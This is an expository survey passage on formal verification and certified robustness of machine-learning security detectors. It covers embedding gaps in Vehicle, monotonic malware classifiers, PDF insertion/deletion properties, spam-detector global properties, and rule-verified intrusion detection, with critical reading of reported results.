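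### Conditions in real units

Developers usually scale features before the network reads them. Suppose the flow detector receives f/10, g/20 and t/40. The sample (2, 1, 3) becomes (0.2, 0.05, 0.075), and the equation t = f + g becomes

40t′ = 10f′ + 20g′.

If the developer forgets the scaling and writes t′ = f′ + g′, the query describes flows where t = 4f + 2g. The only real flow that satisfies this equation has zero bytes. The verifier might well return a proof, but the proof would not cover any real flow that carries data.

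Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful quantities and network inputs the embedding gap. The specification language Vehicle is designed to close it. The example in *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) is a car controller that has to work when its sensors place the car within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road. The user writes this condition in metres and supplies the scaling formula (x + 4)/8. Vehicle's compiler turns the condition into limits of 0.09375 and 0.90625 on the network's inputs, and converts any counterexample back into metres. Researchers have also used Vehicle to write rules for intrusion detectors, which a later section covers.

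For the padding attack, a Vehicle user could introduce a variable a for the amount of padding and apply the detector to (2 + a, 1, 3 + a). A VNN-LIB query cannot include a, so the compiler solves for it, getting a = f − 2, and produces conditions on f, g and t only. This works only if the compiler's algebra solver can recover the user's quantities from the network's inputs, so a solver limited to linear arithmetic supports only linear formulas. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey also exclude specifications with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers, since verifiers can't check them.

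Vehicle makes specifications easier to read and check, but it doesn't make verifiers more powerful. When compiling for Marabou, which accepts only linear constraints, Vehicle rejects non-linear specifications and shows the user where the non-linearity arose. Showing the location is useful because some of Vehicle's example specifications are over 300 lines long.

### Putting the feature computation inside the network

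Verifiers often support operations inside a network that they don't support in a query. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can handle sigmoid and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT can handle rounding down to a whole number. A developer can therefore add layers in front of the detector to calculate its features. The query then needs only a box around simpler inputs, such as ten packet sizes. Because the added layers calculate the total, mean and deviation from those sizes, the features are always consistent, and any counterexample includes the packet sizes that produce it. A rounding layer in front of the detector also ensures that it never receives a fractional count.

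The verifier must also bound the added operations, each of which introduces error that it may need to remove by splitting. The proof also applies to a larger model than the one in use. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to merging several networks into one file, and it applies equally here because a small difference between the added layers and the real extractor could invalidate the proof.

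Adding computation to the network can also reduce the number of inputs. To verify image classifiers against blur, Le, Duong and colleagues built the blur into the network and used its strength as a single input between 0 and 1, instead of letting every pixel vary (*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, 2026). The padding layer above does the same for flows.

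### Describing valid inputs with a generative model

If nobody can write formulas for the valid inputs, a developer can try to learn what they look like by training a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic examples. The developer then connects the model's output to the classifier and checks whether any generated example gets the wrong label. The only input condition in this query is a range for each random number.

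Le and colleagues use a generator to describe an attacker's noise. In the radio systems they study, one network compresses an image into 16 to 64 numbers for transmission, another reconstructs the image, and a third classifies it. The attacker adds noise to the transmitted numbers without knowing which image they represent. Le and colleagues train the generator to produce noise that causes errors, stays under a power limit and resembles natural interference.

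VSCAN encodes the generator as a mixed-integer program and finds the lowest and highest value of each noise component. It then verifies the other networks for all noise in the resulting box. This keeps the generator's ReLUs out of the main query, but it loses every relation between the noise components, so counterexamples can be spurious. VSCAN therefore checks whether the generator can produce a failure.

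Le and colleagues write the power limit as yⱼ² ≤ ρ for each noise component, and chose a solver that accepts quadratic constraints. This constraint doesn't need such a solver. Because it limits each component separately, it can be rewritten as the box constraint −√ρ ≤ yⱼ ≤ √ρ. A limit on the total power would have been genuinely quadratic.

VSCAN proved robustness for 263 of 600 queries. A gradient attack found failures in 291, while sampling noise from the generator found failures in only 241 on average. Le and colleagues suggest that the generator may not cover the whole space of possible noise. Alternatively, random sampling may have missed failures that the generator could produce. The version of VSCAN that uses α,β-CROWN supports this explanation, because it also found failures in 291 queries and is supposed to check each one against the generator.

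The queries cover only part of what the generator can produce. Each query restricts the generator's random inputs to an interval, such as −1 to −0.8. If all 16 or more inputs must lie in the same interval, as the notation suggests, ten such intervals cover at most one part in 10^15 of the input space. The noise boxes probably cover a larger share of the generator's outputs, but the 263 proofs are not evidence that the system resists everything the generator can produce.

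Verification quickly becomes harder as the number of noise components grows. In tests with 300 queries for each size, VSCAN's version with NeuralSAT proved 150 with 16 components and only one with 64. Most of the 64-component queries timed out, and the gradient attack succeeded on 91 of them, compared with 106 of the 16-component queries. These results show that the smaller systems were easier to verify, but not that they were harder to attack, so they don't establish Le and colleagues' conclusion that smaller representations are more secure.

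Even a complete proof covers only the inputs the generator produces. Suppose a generator has learned the padding attack on the flow detector almost correctly, and outputs (2 + a, 1, 3 + 0.9a) for up to 3 kilobytes of padding. The lowest score among these outputs is 0.2, at a = 3, so a verifier proves robustness. The real flow with that padding is (5, 1, 6), which scores −0.25 and evades the detector. The proof misses it because the generator's total is 5.7 instead of 6, an error of 5%.

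The developer can allow for such errors by adding a margin around the generator's output. If every real attack lies within the margin, a proof for the enlarged set covers them all. With a margin of 0.3 on t, the verifier would find (5, 1, 6). But a larger margin includes more impossible inputs, and the developer can measure the generator's error only on known attacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen real flows all fall within the margin, probably less than 0.3% of such flows fall outside it. However, attackers don't choose their flows at random, and they can look for flows that the generator never learned to produce.

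## What can be proved about attackers who add or remove content in files and accounts?

If an attacker can change features in only one direction, a developer doesn't have to describe realistic inputs in much detail. Suppose the attacker can add imports, strings and sections to a malicious program but can't remove any. If raising a feature never lowers the maliciousness score, no number of additions will help the attacker evade detection. This guarantee doesn't require a limit ε on the size of the change or a generative model of valid files.

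### Classifiers that additions can't fool

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector on this idea. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ ⟹ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The lowest score an attacker can reach by adding content is then the original file's score. On malware, certified robust accuracy against additions therefore equals the ordinary detection rate, and there is no need to run a verifier on individual files.

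One way to make a model monotonic is to forbid negative weights. For example, a linear detector might have three yes/no features: whether a program is packed (compressed or encrypted to hide its contents), whether it injects code into other processes, and whether it contains strings from a video game.

score = 3·packed + 2·injects − 5·game − 1

A packed program that injects code scores 4. If the attacker adds game strings, as in the Cylance bypass, the score falls to −1 and the detector labels the program benign. If training keeps every weight at 0 or above, the weight on game strings cannot go below 0, so with the other weights unchanged the malware still scores at least 4. The same restriction works for a network with many layers, because raising an input never lowers the input to any ReLU, a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and the next layer adds these outputs with non-negative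 weights.

The restriction causes some false alarms, because a monotonic detector can't treat content that anyone could add as evidence that a file is benign. A real video game that is packed scored −3 under the old weights but scores 2 under the new ones, so the detector now flags it.

Non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity, but they also rule out many monotonic functions that would fit the data better. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with this restriction and then relaxed it to regain accuracy, but a relaxed network is no longer monotonic by construction. Incer and colleagues instead used boosted trees, which the XGBoost library keeps monotonic by limiting the values allowed on each side of every split.

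The idea also suits detectors that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to execution logs, so that a new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but can't lower it, even if malware does harmless things afterwards.

### Choosing features that only go up

Monotonicity protects a detector only if the attacker can't lower the features. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of yes/no features from an earlier detector to see which way an attacker could easily change each one. They dropped features that are easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts and the names of its mutexes (markers that malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice).

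Some features became usable after a redesign. An attacker can easily switch packers, which would turn one flag off and another on, so the redesign replaced the separate flags with a single one for "any packer". It merged static and dynamic imports for the same reason. It also reversed the flag for digital signatures, making it 1 when a trusted company has not signed the file, because an attacker can strip a Microsoft signature but presumably can't obtain one.

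Counts of file operations became thresholds, such as "the program opened at least 32 files". But the published list of the model's most-used features includes names like FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4, which look like ranges. If that feature is on only for counts from 2 to 4, an attacker can turn it off by writing more files, and the guarantee fails for that feature even though the trees are monotonic.

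Incer and colleagues tested the detector on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with 0.9%. They call the difference of 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector had about 200,000 features and the monotonic one about 100,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of dropping features.

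A defender can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either one does. One such pair caught 73% of the malware with about 1% false positives. The monotonic detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points. An attacker can't undo those detections by adding content, but could still evade the detections that make up the other 17 points.

Microsoft explains that an attacker facing monotonic models has to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones. Monotonicity does not protect against such removal, or against replacing one component with an equivalent one.

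### Insertions and deletions in a PDF

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out to cover deletions too in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A PDF is a tree of objects. Subtrees such as /Pages, /Metadata and /OpenAction sit directly under its root, and /OpenAction can run a script when someone opens the file. Their detector uses 3,514 yes/no features, each indicating whether a particular path exists in the tree.

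Subtree distance measures an attacker's changes to a PDF by counting the subtrees directly under the root that differ between the original and modified files. Inserting a thousand pages changes only the /Pages subtree, so the distance is 1, even though the insertion may switch on as many as 1,195 features. Under a cap on the number of changed features, this easy attack would count as a very large one.

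The tree has 42 possible top-level subtrees, and each corresponds to a continuous block of features. An insertion property for one subtree is therefore just a box:

- for features in the chosen subtree, x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1;
- for all other features, x′_i = x_i.

For a deletion, the first line becomes 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i. Checking insertions into any one subtree takes 42 boxes per file, or 143,472 for the 3,416 malicious test files. Checking deletions takes fewer than five boxes per file on average, because most files have only a few subtrees to delete from.

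Each box also contains vectors that no working exploit has, such as one with a script object but not the entry that makes it run. Chen, Wang and colleagues accept this as long as the detector doesn't start flagging benign files.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. At each step they added two losses with equal weight, one for the original files and one for the worst score that interval-based bounds allowed anywhere in the boxes. The table gives the false positive rate and the certified robust accuracy on malicious files:

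| Model | False positives | Delete in 1 subtree | Insert in 1 | Delete in 2 | Insert in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, both kinds of change | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Monotonic trees (100) | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
| Verified training, insertion in 1 | 0.59% | 46.43% | 99.77% | 1.26% | 0% |
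| Verified training, deletion in 1 and insertion in 1 | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| The same, plus insertion in all 42 | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

Training for insertions alone made the network much worse on deletions, so a developer has to train for both. The network trained for both kept 99.74% ordinary accuracy, but its false positives rose from about 2 of the 2,698 benign test files to 15. At those rates, a million benign attachments would produce about 5,600 false alarms instead of 700.

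Some of the certified figures are too low because the bounds are loose. For another of their models, trained only for unlimited insertion, the verifier certified 99.21% of files for insertion into all 42 subtrees but only 91.86% for insertion into one. Inserting into one subtree is a special case of inserting into all of them, so at least 99.21% of the files must also resist insertion into one.

The gradient attack overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness. It failed on 84.6% of files when it could insert into one subtree, and on 94.7% when it could insert into all 42. An attacker who can insert into all 42 can still choose to insert into only one, so the attack must have missed evasions that it had found under the tighter limit.

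### Attackers who ignore the proved limits

Real attackers can change more than one subtree, so Chen, Wang and colleagues ran an evolutionary attack that randomly inserts, deletes and replaces objects, keeps the variants that score best, and opens each variant in a sandbox to check that the exploit still works. Given between three days and two weeks per model, the attack evaded the network with both one-subtree properties on every starting file, but it needed up to 43 edits per file, compared with two for the ordinary network.

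The same attack made little progress against the monotonic trees, because it kept deleting the exploit. So the researchers added an edit that moves the exploit to a different trigger, for example from the action that runs when the file opens to one attached to a page. A single move got about 70% of the files past the trees, and further edits got the rest past.

The one-subtree properties don't strictly cover such a move, though the paper says they do because a move consists of a deletion and an insertion. A move changes one feature from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the new vector lies in neither the deletion boxes nor the insertion boxes. This attack failed against the network in testing, but that result is not part of the proof.

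The model with all three properties was the hardest to evade. It still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack that combined moves with edits spread over many subtrees, although the attack's search had stalled and a better search might have lowered that figure further.

An attacker can also insert the exploit into a benign PDF. The deletion and insertion properties don't apply to this attack because they cover only changes to malicious PDFs in the test set. The ordinary network and the network with the two one-subtree properties both missed all 250 of these files. The monotonic trees caught 48.8%, and the model with three properties caught 50.8%, a difference of five files.

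### Properties that hold for every account

Two years later, Chen and colleagues defined five global properties, starting with the monotonicity property from the first section. Below, F is the score, where 0 or more means malicious, and p is that score converted to a probability. Low-cost features are features an attacker can change to almost any value without much time or money.

| Property | Requirement for all x and x′ | Reason |
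|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if only feature j rises, F never falls (or never rises) | the attacker should have to make the expensive change |
| Stability | if only low-cost feature j differs, F changes by at most c | no free change should move the score very far |
| High confidence | if p(x) ≥ 0.98 and only low-cost features differ, x′ is still malicious | cheap features may decide borderline cases but not clear ones |
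| Redundancy | the same, if the attacker leaves at least one group of low-cost features untouched | the attacker should have to change several kinds of thing |
| Small neighbourhood | if no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, F changes by at most c·ε | small changes to many features shouldn't add up |

The researchers collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum to decide which features are expensive for a spammer to change. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, while those with longer names cost $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers. The researchers therefore required that a longer name never lower the suspicion score and that more followers never raise it, so a spammer has to pay for a shorter name or more followers to look less suspicious on these features.

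The constants determine how much protection the other properties give. The proofs for spam accounts and spam links are correct, but their constants are so large that they rule out very little evasion. If p is the usual logistic function of F, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set the stability constant to 8. A change to one free feature can then lower an account's score from 7.9, which corresponds to a 99.96% probability of spam, to −0.1 without violating the property. For spam links, the small-neighbourhood property lets the score move by 15.

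### Training until the verifier finds nothing

The classifier is a list of rules, a slightly more general form of boosted trees. Each rule adds a number to the score if its conditions hold. The verifier represents each condition with a 0/1 variable and copies these variables for a second input, x′. It then uses an integer-programming solver to search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.

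In their example for cryptojacking, the solver finds that a page with one web worker scores higher than the same page with three. One rule, with value R₁, decides the first score, and another, with value R₂, decides the second. Training then continues as follows:

1. The program adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, which removes this counterexample along with every other pair that triggers the same rules.
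2. It replaces the rules' sharp conditions with smooth ones, so that gradient descent can adjust them.
3. It trains for one pass through the data, moving the weights back whenever they break a constraint.
4. It restores the sharp conditions and calls the verifier again.

The constraints accumulate over the rounds. When the verifier finds no more violations, the program adds another tree to improve accuracy and starts repairing again. The repair fails if no set of rule values satisfies all the constraints.

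Chen and colleagues tested this on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links from tweets. Each cell gives the share of malicious samples caught, followed by the false positive rate:

| Property enforced | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100%, 0.3% | 87.0%, 2.3% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 100%, 0.3% | 83.2%, 3.2% | 96.3%, 3.5% |
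| Stability | 100%, 0.3% | 86.0%, 2.1% | 92.9%, 3.3% |
| High confidence | 100%, 0.3% | 86.1%, 2.6% | 97.6%, 5.4% |
| Redundancy | not specified | 85.5%, 3.2% | not specified |
| Small neighbourhood | 100%, 0.3% | 83.9%, 2.5% | 97.1%, 2.8% |
| All those specified | 100%, 3.2% | 81.6%, 2.4% | not reported |

They describe the loss in performance as modest. That seems fair for spam accounts, where five properties together lowered detection by 5.4 points. But the cryptojacking detector raised about ten times as many false alarms with all its properties as without them. Training also took a median of 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

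If a developer wants only monotonicity, XGBoost's built-in constraint is a better choice than the loop. It caught 86.7% of spam accounts and 99.4% of spam links, more than the new method, with fewer false positives. A network with non-negative weights caught only 78.3% of the accounts, which confirms how restrictive that approach is.

The loop is more useful for properties that no built-in option can enforce. With the high-confidence property, the detector still used features that attackers can easily change and caught 97.6% of spam links, compared with 79.9% for a tree model of the same size without those features. Adversarial training was not a substitute, because a gradient attack found violations in every spam-link network trained that way.

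### Which changes are cheap?

All these guarantees depend on a judgement about what attackers can easily change. For spam accounts, the high-confidence property covers changes to only one easily changed feature at a time. The redundancy property also covers changes to both features in one group, such as the total number of tweets and the daily average.

A single action can change more than that. Suppose a spammer has posted 100 tweets, 80 of them with links, and then posts 100 harmless tweets without links or mentions. The number of tweets doubles, the share with links falls from 80% to 40%, and the share that mention other users also falls. These features belong to three different groups, so even the redundancy property doesn't cover this free and obvious evasion. A specification based on the attacker's actions, rather than on groups of the detector's inputs, would let all the affected features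 change together.

Prices can change too. If followers become cheap, the property about followers starts to help the attacker, because it guarantees that buying more of them never makes an account look more suspicious to the classifier. Only checking market prices again would reveal the problem.

Whether an attacker can remove content from malware depends partly on who the attacker is. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that removing an import generally takes access to the source code, which the malware's author has but someone who rents it ready-made may not. As the section on realistic inputs described, Android attackers have found a way to hide function calls that earlier researchers assumed attackers couldn't remove.

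Detectors need retraining, even though it doesn't fix a wrong assumption about attackers. When Incer and colleagues trained their monotonic detector on data up to March 2013 and didn't retrain it, its detection rate fell from 57% to 44% by June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. Attackers still couldn't undo a detection by adding content, but this guarantee covered fewer detections.

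### Malware detectors that are robust by design

Gimenez and colleagues state the general condition for such guarantees. If the model is monotonic and no change available to the attacker lowers any feature, then no sequence of those changes can turn a detection into a miss.

Conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably processed features. A robust detector's own label is already a feature that the attacker can't lower, so the theorem guarantees that suitable features exist but doesn't help anyone find them.

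To satisfy the condition, they picked 40 features whose values are hard to reduce without source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, and tested on malware from 550 other families. They also ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected samples. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

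| Detector | Features | AUC | Samples that resisted every attack | Proof under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% | no |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% | no |
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% | yes |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% | yes |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% | no |
| Random forest | EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% | no |
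| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% | no |

The monotonic network on EMBER features was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Padding a file lowers some of the byte frequencies among those features, and a monotonic model gives no protection when added content can lower its inputs.

The two detectors with proofs are far less accurate than the others. The random forest on the 40 chosen features resisted the attacks almost as well with a much higher AUC, and Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best trade-off. But it has no guarantee against attacks other than the eight tested, and a test on 200 samples can't distinguish a detector that nobody can evade from one that fails about 1% of the time.

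Monotonicity reduced detection much less for the Twitter accounts, by only 0.3 points with XGBoost's built-in constraint. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues constrained only some of the 15 features and let increases in a few, such as followers, make an account look less suspicious. In the malware detectors, no increase in a feature could make a file look less suspicious.

ERDALT, the last detector in the table, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to an equivalent function. The count of CreateFile calls falls by 1 and the count for the other function rises by 1, so neither count is a safe feature on its own, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT's first layer computes weighted sums of the features. Training adjusts the weights towards sums that none of the known attacks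 lowers, and a monotonic network takes these sums as input.

ERDALT is provably robust if the developer knows every possible change to the feature vector and the first layer satisfies the condition for all of them. In practice, it learned from 1,033 modified files, and some attacks still succeeded. The proof also requires a finite list of possible changes, which in effect means that an edit should change every program's features in much the same way. Replacing one call with another meets this requirement, but padding does not. Appending zeros to a file lowers the shares of its other bytes by amounts that depend on the file's contents, so there are far too many possible changes to list.

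*More Is Never Less* (2026) seeks an easier way to guarantee robustness to additions, by building it into the model's structure. It uses a monotonic form of multiple-instance learning, in which a model treats an object as a collection of parts. If the model scores each part separately and takes the highest score, adding a part can never lower the overall score. The score for an individual part doesn't have to be monotonic, so the model can still use signs that a part is harmless. However, this design protects only against adding whole new parts. An attacker who can edit the most suspicious part, or split it in two, may still lower the overall score.

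## Can rules about network traffic be proved for an intrusion detector?

The guarantees for files and accounts depend on features that attackers find hard to change in one direction. A network flow has fewer such features, because an attacker who controls one end of a connection can send more or fewer packets and make them larger or smaller. But protocols have strict formats, and some attacks work only if the traffic follows a certain pattern. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) wrote constraints like these as rules and proved that a small neural network satisfies them.

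They wanted the detector to work on unfamiliar networks as well as to resist evasion. Intrusion detectors often do well on the dataset they learned from and badly on traffic from elsewhere. In an earlier comparison that Flood and colleagues cite, F1 fell from nearly 1 to below 0.5 when detectors met another dataset. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

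### Related, bounded and unknown features

For each of the first ten packets in a flow, the detector reads the size, the direction, the time since the previous packet and the TCP flags, which are markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. It also reads the protocol and TimeElapsed, the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. These 42 inputs feed a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons and about 44,000 parameters.

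Flood and colleagues sort the features by what an expert knows about them:

- A related feature is directly relevant to the label. When an attacker floods a web server by requesting a page over and over, TimeElapsed is very short, so it is a related feature. A rule can require one fixed label whenever the feature lies in a given interval.
- A bounded feature can vary within an interval without affecting the label. The size of a web request naturally varies a little, so small differences shouldn't matter, although a very large request might still be suspicious. If two flows differ only in this feature, and both values lie in the interval, they must get the same label.
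- An unknown feature has no rule, and the network learns from data how to use it.

The same feature can belong to different categories for different attacks. The simplest rule in the study concerns nmap, a tool that scans a network for open ports. In words, if the same two addresses were in contact very recently, and the first three packets are about the size that nmap sends, the flow is malicious. In symbols:

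for all x: TimeElapsed(x) ≤ β and αᵢ ≤ sizeᵢ(x) ≤ βᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3 ⟹ N(x) = malicious.

N is the network, and the α's and β's are limits the researchers chose. The property is global, so the other features can take any value. The network still has to label flows that no rule covers, which a detector made only of hand-written rules could not do.

The denial-of-service detector has four main rules:

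| Rule | Conditions | Required label |
|---|---|---|
| invalidHTTP | the flow doesn't open with a valid TCP handshake and web request | malicious |
| GoodHTTP | valid opening, normal gaps between packets, normal sizes, long TimeElapsed | benign |
| HulkAttacks | the same, but with a short TimeElapsed | benign, as printed |
| SlowIATsAttacks | valid handshake, abnormal gaps between packets | malicious |

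The "benign" label for HulkAttacks is almost certainly a misprint, because Hulk is a flooding tool and the text describes these flows as attacks. The rule also differs from GoodHTTP only in TimeElapsed, so if both rules gave the label "benign", TimeElapsed would not affect how these flows are classified. Flood's thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), prints the same label. The researchers' published code should show which version they ran.

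### Training on flows that break the rules

After ordinary training, the network satisfied none of the nmap properties, even when Flood and colleagues narrowed the limits. Training data contains only some of the flows a rule covers. Suppose the recorded attacks all have a TimeElapsed below 0.0003 on the network's scale, but anything up to 0.0008 is malicious under the rule. A network can fit the recorded attacks perfectly and still label a flow at 0.0007 benign.

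To fix this, the researchers used adversarial training, but they searched the region each rule describes instead of a box around each sample, and took the correct label from the rule. In the example, the gradient attack would find the vector at 0.0007, and the network would train on it with the label "malicious". As training continues, the network's boundary moves towards the rule's limit, and the attack finds fewer violations.

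A failed attack doesn't prove that a rule holds, so the researchers wrote the rules in the specification language Vehicle and checked them with the verifier Marabou. Checking all the global rules took about eight minutes in total, fast enough that a developer could repeat the proofs every time the detector is retrained.

### Results on unfamiliar traffic

Flood and colleagues trained the denial-of-service detector on CIC IDS 2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks and benign traffic, and tested it on two others. The first was the 2018 version of that dataset. The second combined benign traffic from the 2018 version with new attacks that they generated using the tool DetGen, varying the attacker's bandwidth and the size of the web pages. They also tested LUCID, an established denial-of-service detector with a more complicated design.

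| Detector | CIC IDS 2018 | DetGen |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.5583 | 0.5622 |
| LUCID | 0.5421 | 0.5468 |
| Small network, trained on rule violations and verified | 0.9111 | 0.9521 |

These numbers are labelled F1 scores in the paper's caption and in the thesis's column heading, but accuracy in the paper's column heading. The data was split evenly between malicious and benign flows, so a detector that labels everything malicious would get an accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67. If the scores are F1, the ordinary network and LUCID both did worse than that. Under either label, the baselines were close to useless on the new data, so the large improvement starts from a very low point.

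The detector also recognised attacks that were absent from its training data. Trained only on denial-of-service attacks and benign traffic, it scored 0.8871 on SSH password guessing in the 2018 dataset and 0.8938 on FTP password guessing from DetGen, compared with 0.4456 and 0.4914 without the rule-based training. With the rule-based training, it scored 0.8059 on DetGen's SSH attacks.

The researchers had written rules for these login attacks too, and the verifier proved them even though training had never used them. Each rule fixes all ten packet sizes to those of a login and requires the label "malicious" if TimeElapsed is short. Password guessing, like flooding, makes many connections in quick succession. The result is therefore good evidence that the network learned to use TimeElapsed, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise an attack that needs only one connection.

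### Does the improvement come from the proof?

Running a verifier doesn't change a network's weights, so the detector would have had the same scores if Flood and colleagues had skipped the final check. The proof could only have helped indirectly, by exposing mistakes in the rules or leading the researchers to keep training until the rules held.

The choice of property also matters. Flood and colleagues trained another network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each feature and verified that it was locally robust around each input point. It scored only 0.5792 on the test data, about the same as the ordinary network. They explain that such small, arbitrary changes don't follow the structure of network traffic, so training on them teaches the network little about traffic from elsewhere.

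Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found a similar gap with four detectors trained on a corrected version of the 2017 dataset. With false alarms on about 1% of benign flows, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks under the strongest small perturbations tested. Most of these figures come from failed attacks rather than proofs, but an exact search confirmed them for the two tree ensembles. When Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data, detection of the missing family averaged 76.2% for a random forest and only 22.8% for a transformer.

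The most telling evidence comes from another experiment by Flood and colleagues, who selected several networks that had scored at least 0.85 on the denial-of-service test data and attacked them with small unconstrained changes. The networks' accuracy on the rule-based training examples ranged from about 0% to about 100%. A network near 0% breaks the rules on almost all of these examples, so the rules can't be proved for it, yet it did well on unfamiliar traffic. The paper doesn't explain why. It reports that the networks with high accuracy on the rule-based examples resisted the small changes better.

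So good generalisation does not require the proof, and the expert knowledge in the extra training data more likely caused the improvement. *PANTS* (2024), a study of adversarial traffic, also found that training on realisable examples that keep their original meaning is more useful than training on examples without those limits. But the networks near 0% suggest that something else in the training may have contributed.

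Two simpler comparisons would help separate the causes. The researchers could have trained a network on random vectors from the rules' regions, without a gradient attack or a verifier. They could also have tested a detector that only compares TimeElapsed with a threshold. If that detector did nearly as well, the neural network would have added little to what the experts already knew.

### What the proofs cover

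A global rule covers infinitely many vectors, but this doesn't mean that it covers much real traffic. Flood and colleagues therefore counted how many recorded flows met the conditions of their rules:

| Rules | Training flows covered | Test flows covered |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, all malicious rules | 99.92% | 100% |
| Denial of service, proved malicious rules | 65.61% | 82.83% |
| Denial of service, benign rules | 7.11% | 2.22% |
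| SSH logins, all malicious rules | 100% | 100% |
| SSH logins, proved malicious rules | 40.94% | 57.44% |
| SSH logins, benign rules | 10.88% | 0.12% |

The detector is certain to label a malicious flow correctly if the flow meets a proved rule for malicious traffic. In the test data, 183,727 of the 221,801 denial-of-service flows (82.83%) meet such a rule, but the attackers recorded there weren't trying to evade this detector. An attacker can change a flow until it no longer meets the rule, and the proof doesn't cover the changed flow, so 82.83% is not a certified robust accuracy.

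An operator would have almost no guarantee against false alarms, because the vast majority of benign flows would have no proof. Only 4,696 of 211,174 benign test flows met the benign rules for the denial-of-service detector, and 123 of 102,624 met those for SSH. These figures are low because the rules target only some kinds of benign traffic, which is why Flood and colleagues call the benign coverage encouraging.

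A proved benign rule can help an attacker. TimeElapsed measures the time between flows from one address to another. If an attacker controls thousands of computers and each one contacts the server occasionally, every flow can have a long TimeElapsed. If the flows also meet the rule's other conditions, the proof of GoodHTTP guarantees that the detector will label them all benign.

The malicious rules have the opposite problem. The printed version defines a valid handshake as packets of exactly 52, 52 and 40 bytes. Linux computers usually open a connection with a 60-byte packet, so invalidHTTP would require the detector to label ordinary Linux visitors malicious. It would also require that label for any flow that doesn't use TCP, such as most DNS lookups.

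The 100% coverage of malicious flows is therefore less impressive than it looks. With the misprint corrected, the printed rules classify nearly every flow as malicious except those that meet GoodHTTP and web connections that fail the size condition, for example because they have fewer than ten packets. A detector that obeyed all the rules would raise false alarms on most other benign traffic. But a score of 0.91 on evenly split data, whether it is accuracy or F1, means at most about a fifth of benign flows raised false alarms. Either most of the benign test flows were short web connections, or the verifier proved narrower rules than the printed ones. The second seems more likely, since the proved rules also cover fewer malicious flows than the full set does. Flood and colleagues don't report how many benign flows meet the malicious rules, which would be the most useful number for judging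 those rules.

When the rules' limits were varied, the verifier could prove that flows with abnormal gaps between packets are classified as malicious for much larger values of TimeElapsed than flows with normal gaps. The detector had evidently learned to treat abnormal gaps themselves as suspicious.

The researchers also used Marabou to search for flows that evade a separate detector of SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through a web form. Delaying packets worked far better than making them larger, and changing TCP flags never worked. The detector depended heavily on timing, which an attacker can easily change. It had no rule-based training, so the result doesn't show that the verified detector has the same weakness.

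### What the researchers gave up to get proofs

Flood and colleagues left out features that the extractor computes from other features, such as mean packet size, because the formulas connecting them are hard to write in Vehicle. This restricts the detector as well as the rules, so a company whose detector reads ordinary flow summaries couldn't adopt these proofs without replacing its feature extractor.

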